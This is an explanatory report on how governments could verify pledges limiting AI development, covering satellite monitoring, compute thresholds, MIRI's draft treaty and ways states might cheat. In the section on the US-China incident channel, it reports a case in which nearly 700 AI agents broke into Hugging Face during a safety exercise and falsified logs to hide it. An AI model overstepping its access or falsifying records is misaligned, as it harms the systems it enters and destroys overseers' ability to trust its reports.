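# Verifying a rival's AI development program: monitoring, decoy projects and cheating on pledges

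## What it means to verify an AI pledge, and where governments stand

Verifying an AI pledge means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping a promise to limit or disclose its work on advanced AI. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. Verification became a public dispute in September 2026, in the days before the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said on Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown. He also dismissed the comparison with the Soviet Union, with which Ronald Reagan had signed an arms treaty under the motto "trust, but verify". "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks said, according to the Associated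 Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Researchers who work on the problem argue that much could be verified. They start from the fact that training a leading model takes many specialised processors and a lot of electricity, and a state would struggle to hide either. Whether Sacks is right depends on how good the evidence from each method is and on which promise he had in mind, since some promises are far easier to check than others.

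### The parts of an AI program

A frontier AI program, one that builds models at or near the best in the world, consists of chips, electric power, data centers, staff, data, algorithms and the finished models. An outsider can see some of these by satellite, but others are almost impossible to observe.

Chips come first because everything else depends on them. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large models, such as Nvidia's H200, which in November 2026 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under American licences. One H200 performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision common in training, and draws up to 700 watts. In 100 days, 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of their rated speed would carry out about 3.5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). That total is the run's training compute, the usual measure of its size.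 Not counting cooling, the chips would draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 55,000 American homes.

Loads like that need substations, cooling plant and large buildings, all of which show up in satellite pictures. Individual chips are harder to spot because they travel in ordinary freight. A state can also use chips that it does not own or house, which is partly why the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on November 16, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new restrictions reach overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. A verifier who counted only the chips on Chinese soil would miss the chips in those data centers.

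Staff leave weaker traces. Researchers publish, change employers and sometimes all stop publishing at once. Data and algorithms leave even fewer traces, and an algorithm may be an idea that one engineer carries to a new job. A finished model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained in The Indian Express that once a developer has released weights for download, it has little power to control or withdraw the copies. A rival can also obtain part of a model's ability without its weights by training its own model on the first one's outputs, a practice called distillation.

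The main difference from nuclear arms control is that an AI model, unlike plutonium, can be copied perfectly and sent electronically. Inspectors can count the bulky inputs, such as chips, but not the models themselves. The inputs are also ambiguous, because the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. War on the Rocks (2026) observed that this general usefulness makes cheating harder to detect and states less willing to disclose what they have.

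### What a verifier judges

Monitoring is collecting evidence, such as photographs, customs records, meter readings and inspectors' counts, and verification is using that evidence to judge whether a rival has kept its pledge. Two governments can look at the same photograph and disagree about compliance, because they read the pledge differently or because one tolerates more doubt. Reciprocal monitoring, in which each rival lets the other observe its AI program, would therefore not by itself settle whether either had complied.

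Suppose a state declares twelve data centers holding 900,000 AI chips, and inspectors visit all twelve and count 900,000. They have established correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, but not completeness, meaning that it declared everything. A thirteenth site could hold another half a million chips, and better counting at the declared sites would not reveal it. The two terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. To check completeness, a verifier needs a reason to look somewhere the state has not declared and some means of doing so.

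Pledges also differ in what they require. Under a pledge to notify, a state must tell the other side when something happens, such as an AI system breaking into a foreign network, while under a pledge to limit, it must refrain from something, such as training any model with more than a given amount of compute. A state breaks a pledge to notify by staying silent, but the victim of the break-in may well find out anyway. Breaking a pledge to limit can bring a lasting advantage, which gives the cheater a reason to hide it, and the verifier has to become confident that the banned activity isn't happening anywhere in a large country.

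In May 2026, Sacks thought it "worthwhile to explore" conversations with China about AI, though he expected limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. In September he was talking about a slowdown. The two views are compatible because countries can hold talks about AI without inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

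The United States and China decided in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, blames China's intent more than the staffing. He said in an interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", though this is one party's account of a failed negotiation. He advised his successors to have a formula ready to "test, press and verify" whatever China agreed to.

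Later in 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Four months later, the Associated Press found little progress.

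At the Washington summit in late September, the United States and China committed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, which some observers likened to the Cold War hotline. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese foreign ministry described both commitments in nearly the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

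To set up an incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. VOA cited a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise, and tried to cover their tracks by falsifying logs. A government can pass on only what its companies know and choose to tell it, so falsified logs or a company's silence could lead even an honest state to break a pledge to notify.

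War on the Rocks classed the September commitments as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and found no verification or enforcement in them. Such measures can be useful. In October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this type.

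Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the meeting, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead American negotiator, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he instead told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer. It has Xi calling on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

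TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't settled which operations are "major" or how much human participation is enough. It is hard to see how monitoring would work, because an officer presses the same button whether they have weighed a machine's recommendation or are approving it by reflex, and they wouldn't let a foreign observer stand in the room. The understanding also covers only the use of AI in war, not its development, and Bessent himself said that competition for the lead would go on as before.

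On November 20 Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone, because he had long argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application. The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), which counts Bessent's September meeting with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, as the first. Neither side appears to have published an outcome by early December.

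The two countries have a dialogue, an incident channel, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. None of these includes verification or limits what either country may build.

### China's objections and Britain's plan

Sacks's statement that China had "already rejected" a slowdown goes further than what Beijing has said publicly. On September 14, a foreign ministry spokesman was asked about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. He replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular mechanism. That seems right, because Amodei's essay coupled a slower pace with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China and restricting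 distillation. Officials in Beijing could hardly be expected to consider a slowdown separately from those measures.

State media have been blunter. *China Daily* called the plan a response to Chinese competition and likened it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. An account linked to state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies. This last objection has some force, because a government that cannot check its own laboratories has little to offer a foreign inspector.

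Beijing says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, stated this position on September 28 while calling the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November his colleague Mao Ning described AI as the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groupings, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported. A Chinese national standards committee has also published a safety framework that covers the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping test environments. The framework is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access while a model is in training.

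The US government has been no keener on a binding limit. In Shenzhen, the day before or after agreeing on human control, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to verification, but an outside tester examining a company's model is doing a different job from one state checking on another. The compact is so far a plan for a negotiation, with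 no text against which to check compliance.

### The verifier's questions

If two rivals did pledge a limit, whoever had to check it would face these questions, in roughly this order:

1. What exactly has the rival promised? A promise to develop AI "responsibly" gives an inspector nothing to measure. A ceiling on training compute does.
2. How much can a state learn without the other's consent, using satellites, intercepted signals and the other collection that arms controllers call national technical means?
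3. How many AI chips does the rival have, where are they, and which sites has it left off its list?
4. On what terms will it let inspectors in? Data centers hold commercial and military secrets that have nothing to do with the pledge, and a host that fears spying will keep the door shut.
5. What are the declared chips computing? Checking this is called workload verification, and a correct chip count does not answer it.
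6. Is the program on display the main one, or a decoy program that the state shows to monitors while its real effort runs elsewhere?
7. Can the verifier demand entry, at short notice, to a site that the rival never declared?
8. How much certainty is enough? Perfect detection is out of reach, so the practical standard is adequate verification, under which a verifier would detect any cheating that matters in time to respond.
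9. What will the response be? A rival may leave the pledge, openly or in secret, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can act. This is breakout, and a verifier who detects it helps only if somebody has decided beforehand what to do about it.

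## Writing a pledge that can be checked

Two governments that wanted to restrain AI would first have to decide what to limit. They could limit the chips each side holds, the compute used to train any one model, the research their scientists do, the abilities of finished models, or the release and use of those models. Arms control negotiators have faced the same choice and sometimes settled for limiting only what they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

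In AI, too, the easiest limits to check are not the ones closest to the danger.

| What the pledge limits | How visible a breach would be | How well the limit tracks the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Fairly visible, since few factories make them and large numbers need power and buildings | Loosely, since most chips do harmless work |
| Training compute | Visible at an undeclared site if the run is very large; at a declared site, only to someone who knows what the chips are doing | Fairly well at first, less well each year |
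| Research | Barely visible, since a small team may need only ordinary computers | Closely, but the line between safe and dangerous research is hard to draw |
| Model capability | Visible only to someone who can test the finished model | Most directly |
| Deployment | Obvious for a public product, hidden when an army or laboratory uses its own model | Partly, since a model can be dangerous before release |

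Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A cap on chips would therefore mainly restrict businesses that are not in the AI race. A government could also comply with the cap and still use all its chips for one dangerous model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty limits training compute because a developer can estimate the figure before a run starts and an outsider can check it by monitoring chips. Capability would be the more natural thing to limit, but according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late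 to contain the model.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a run depends on four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Time is in seconds.

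If a pledge forbids any run above 10^26 FLOP, a verifier can estimate the chips and power a breach would need. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization it performs 4 × 10^14 a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Reaching 10^26 in that time would therefore take roughly 29,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw 20 megawatts, and servers, networking and cooling would bring the whole site to roughly 40 megawatts.

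With newer chips, the same breach would take fewer chips and less power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so each TPU matched about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the power draw of a single AI chip at around 1,000 watts. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12,000 of these TPUs and 23 megawatts, if the rest of the site again doubled the power.

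Leading developers are well past 10^26. The largest run Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an outsider's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for a 2026 frontier model, "probably Mythos 5". A run of that size would need about 150,000 chips and 300 megawatts on the same TPUs and over the same 100 days.

The number of chips needed also depends on how long the run lasts and how fully the chips are used. Over a year instead of 100 days, the 10^26 run needs only about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts. Commercial developers have little reason to train so slowly, and Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, but a government hiding a program might accept the delay. A treaty must also define an operation, because halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. MIRI would count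 operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, then take the higher total.

The formula is much less useful for a site the rival has already declared. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. From outside, those two days would look like any others, so the verifier would have to find out what the chips had computed.

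### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would run the inspections, and an executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would oversee it. The terms are severe because MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. MIRI concedes that the political will for them does not yet exist.

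The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, the limit on further training is 10^23. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs permission, and anything smaller is unrestricted. Existing models above the 10^24 ceiling could stay in use. These limits are low. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

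Before a training run that needs permission, the developer would have to give the technical body the training code, an estimate of the FLOP the run would use, and supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw something worrying.

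The registration rules would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming they had been scrapped.

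One clause lets the other parties assume that a state was trying to build superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without authorisation. They then have to prove only how much computation the state used, which is easier than proving what it intended.

MIRI chose its thresholds for cluster size and training compute to fit each other. Sixteen H100s, running at 50 percent utilization and 8-bit precision, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training starts to need permission, and about two years to reach 10^24, where it is banned. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the first threshold, but would take impractically long to reach the second.

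MIRI thinks that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unsure about 1,000, and says a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A ceiling of 10^26 would have been far easier to police, but MIRI chose a lower one for a wider margin of safety, arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Governments less worried about extinction might well choose a higher ceiling.

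### How far compute tracks the danger

Training FLOP can be a poor guide to a model's capability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Algorithmic progress is the main reason the proxy weakens. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at 2 to 6 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times, based on the falling price of running models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 times,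 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and also found a median of about 10 times, but its estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts an improvement of about 20 times over the coming year.

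The differences matter a great deal to a verifier. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, this is what an equally able one would take in two years' time:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute after two years (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
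| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 290 |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10^23 | 70 |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 4 × 10^22 | 12 |

If training efficiency improves at Ho's best-guess rate, a model that would exceed a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP today could be trained within MIRI's much lower ceiling by the end of 2028. At the high end of Ho's range, it could be trained on a cluster too small to require registration.

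The table may be too gloomy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on scale. Most of the measured improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, progress over a decade may have been only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 an earlier study estimated for the field. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. If so, a ceiling on compute would itself slow algorithmic progress.

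It probably would to some extent, but a treaty shouldn't depend on it. Ho notes that the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and that its headline results extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that. He also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, and points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability using 3 percent of the original training compute. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Generating examples doesn't adjust the teacher's parameters, so the compute it uses would apparently not count toward the student's total. The draft also leaves existing models in use, so developers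 would have plenty of teachers available.

A developer can also spread a run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that data centers with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Six such sites, drawing roughly 7 megawatts each, would be enough for the 10^26 example, though somewhat more would be needed if slow links between them lowered utilization. Honest developers also have reason to improve the technique, because it lets them grow without waiting for a bigger building.

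MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on a job together, wherever they are, and it restricts research into distributed training. Splitting a prohibited training run across small groups of chips would therefore be a clear legal breach, but no easier to detect. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100s for 100 days. Nineteen groups of 16 would supply them, and each group would be too small to need registering on its own.

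### Compute spent after the main run

Compute ceilings were devised when most of the effort went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Since then, developers have put much more into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had scaled up reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A verifier who judged the two models' capabilities by training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

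MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, as any serious treaty would have to. But the compute is awkward to count, because much of it goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and on the chips that looks a lot like ordinary use of a finished model. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count failed attempts and the compute spent on scoring. Ho says developers have published too little about reinforcement learning for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

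A ceiling on the compute used in each run also does not limit the number of runs. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Better algorithms come from experiments, and under MIRI's terms a laboratory could run any number of them, each below 10^22 FLOP, without telling anyone, provided it avoided restricted research.

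A ceiling on training also does not limit inference, the running of a finished model. A model usually gives better answers when it has more compute to work through a problem, and a state can run thousands of copies at once. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

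That would matter less if existing models could not help build better ones. MIRI judged in August 2025 that they did not obviously seem able to, and wrote the draft on that basis. That judgment already looks out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier, which Epoch AI reads as a sign that AI was speeding up their work. A pledge written now would need some rule about what permitted models may do. That rule would cover inference, which MIRI considers much harder to check than training.

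### Why the number has to change

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. That limit has never needed adjusting, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. A limit on AI development set in floating-point operations (FLOP) needs to be updated over time, because the same amount of computation allows a more capable model each year.

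A fixed threshold for reporting fails differently, by eventually covering too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Inspectors would soon have hundreds of reports to read, most of them about models well behind the frontier. The reporting threshold may therefore have to rise over time, while the threshold for a ban may have to fall.

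MIRI would let the technical body test models from monitored runs and use the results to revise the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the executive council's approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a conference every three years to review the whole agreement. A tenfold yearly gain would compound to a thousandfold between conferences, so much of the threshold revision would happen under the emergency power.

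Its weak point is the council, where the United States and China would each hold a veto. Suppose a new method makes models trained with 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and Chinese laboratories have mastered it but American ones have not. China could use its veto to let the emergency limit lapse on the thirty-first day without breaking any rule. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a schedule of cuts that would take effect unless both sides voted to stop them. They would struggle to agree on the schedule, however, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely.

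### The ban on research

If better algorithms make the ceiling less effective, a pledge could also restrict the research that produces them. MIRI's draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and more efficient AI chips. It still allows research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. The parties would constantly dispute this boundary, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may work just as well on a general one.

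The ban on research is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a few people may be able to develop a banned idea without the chips and electricity that a training run needs. MIRI expects a determined intelligence service to notice a large research effort with many staff and chips, but concedes that work on a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

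Its proposals therefore concentrate on people. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in organisations that had done AI research before. These measures would probably reveal it if fifty well-known scientists left for the same unnamed institute, but they would be much less likely to reveal a team of recent graduates whom nobody was tracking.

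One indirect check on the research ban is to restrict training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the training code would then be evidence of forbidden research somewhere. But a state that had made such a discovery in secret would be unlikely to submit it for inspection, and the check would not cover smaller runs. MIRI also expects the ban to become harder to verify if models that can do AI research spread widely, because there would be fewer human researchers to interview.

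A shorter conference version of the proposal, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains why MIRI keeps the research ban despite all this. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks to a third of its size every year. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of progress. If research continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

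## Watching from outside without the rival's consent

A government can use national technical means, such as satellites, intercepted signals, trade records and spies, without a treaty, but a treaty can make them work better. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest similar commitments for AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

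### The missile gap

The best-known success of monitoring from outside was showing that the Soviet missile force was smaller than Americans feared. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

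In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite sent back film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after several more missions, the official US estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers was 10 to 25, which was probably still too high.

The film could settle the question because the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, was so big that it travelled by rail, and its launch sites therefore had to be near railway lines. Analysts searched along the lines and found very few sites, so they could conclude that very few existed. Failing to find something is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search covered the places where it would have to be.

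Outside monitoring also corrects estimates that are too low. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite pictures to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in western China. Until then, China had operated about 20. The pictures did not show how many of the new silos would hold missiles.

Both kinds of correction would matter to an AI pledge. If Washington wrongly believed that China had a secret site with a million chips, it would have a reason to abandon a pledge that China was keeping. A thorough search that found nothing could remove that reason, if a site that large could not be hidden.

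### What satellites show

The largest AI data centers are big enough to see in satellite images. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators along the building, and a substation nearby. A warehouse of the same size usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

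The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power that the computers use, because nearly all of it turns into heat:

computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. An analyst works out a cooling unit's capacity from its type and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one.

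Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The method is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

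Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power also requires guessing which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers this from what the owner is known to have bought, but a verifier would have no such record for a secret site. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Omaha estimate suggests that they were too pessimistic about power, though they still seem right about the number and type of chips.

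Public tracking has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI used commercial imagery and public records, and an intelligence agency has better versions of both.

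The 46 percent is not a detection rate for hidden sites, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from an announcement, a news report or a database before looking for it from above. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted it to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. It has found some sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings it noticed while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio. None of these companies was trying to hide. American developers also have to file permits that give the number and capacity of their diesel generators. A verifier looking at China could not count on finding such documents online, and substations there are often indoors, out of view from above.

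Satellite pictures can also reveal when a state or company is exaggerating. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about data centers in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with pictures of the sites and found that the two did not always match. Thermal pictures may help here. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* is a sales pitch from SatVu, which sells such pictures, but it makes the plausible claim that heat shows when a site starts running and whether only one building is active on a campus that the owner has called operational. SatVu's pictures have a resolution of 3.5 metres, day and night, and the company told DataCentreNews UK that a planned group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

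### How large a site could stay hidden

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite pictures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that, in a test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The table gives the paper's description of sites of each size, along with the training compute each could deliver in 100 days at 40 percent utilization.

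| Size in H100s | Power | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) | What shows from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 | A large site with heavy cooling and electrical equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of proportion to the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

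Satellites would do fairly well at detecting breaches of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling. Breaking it in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, and a site that large would be well above the minimum size that Clymer's program could find. Breaking it over a year would take only 8,000, which might escape notice. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, because the 290 H100s needed to break it in 100 days fit in three containers.

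Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. But Clymer's program looked for sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a rival deliberately concealed them, although hiding the larger number would be difficult.

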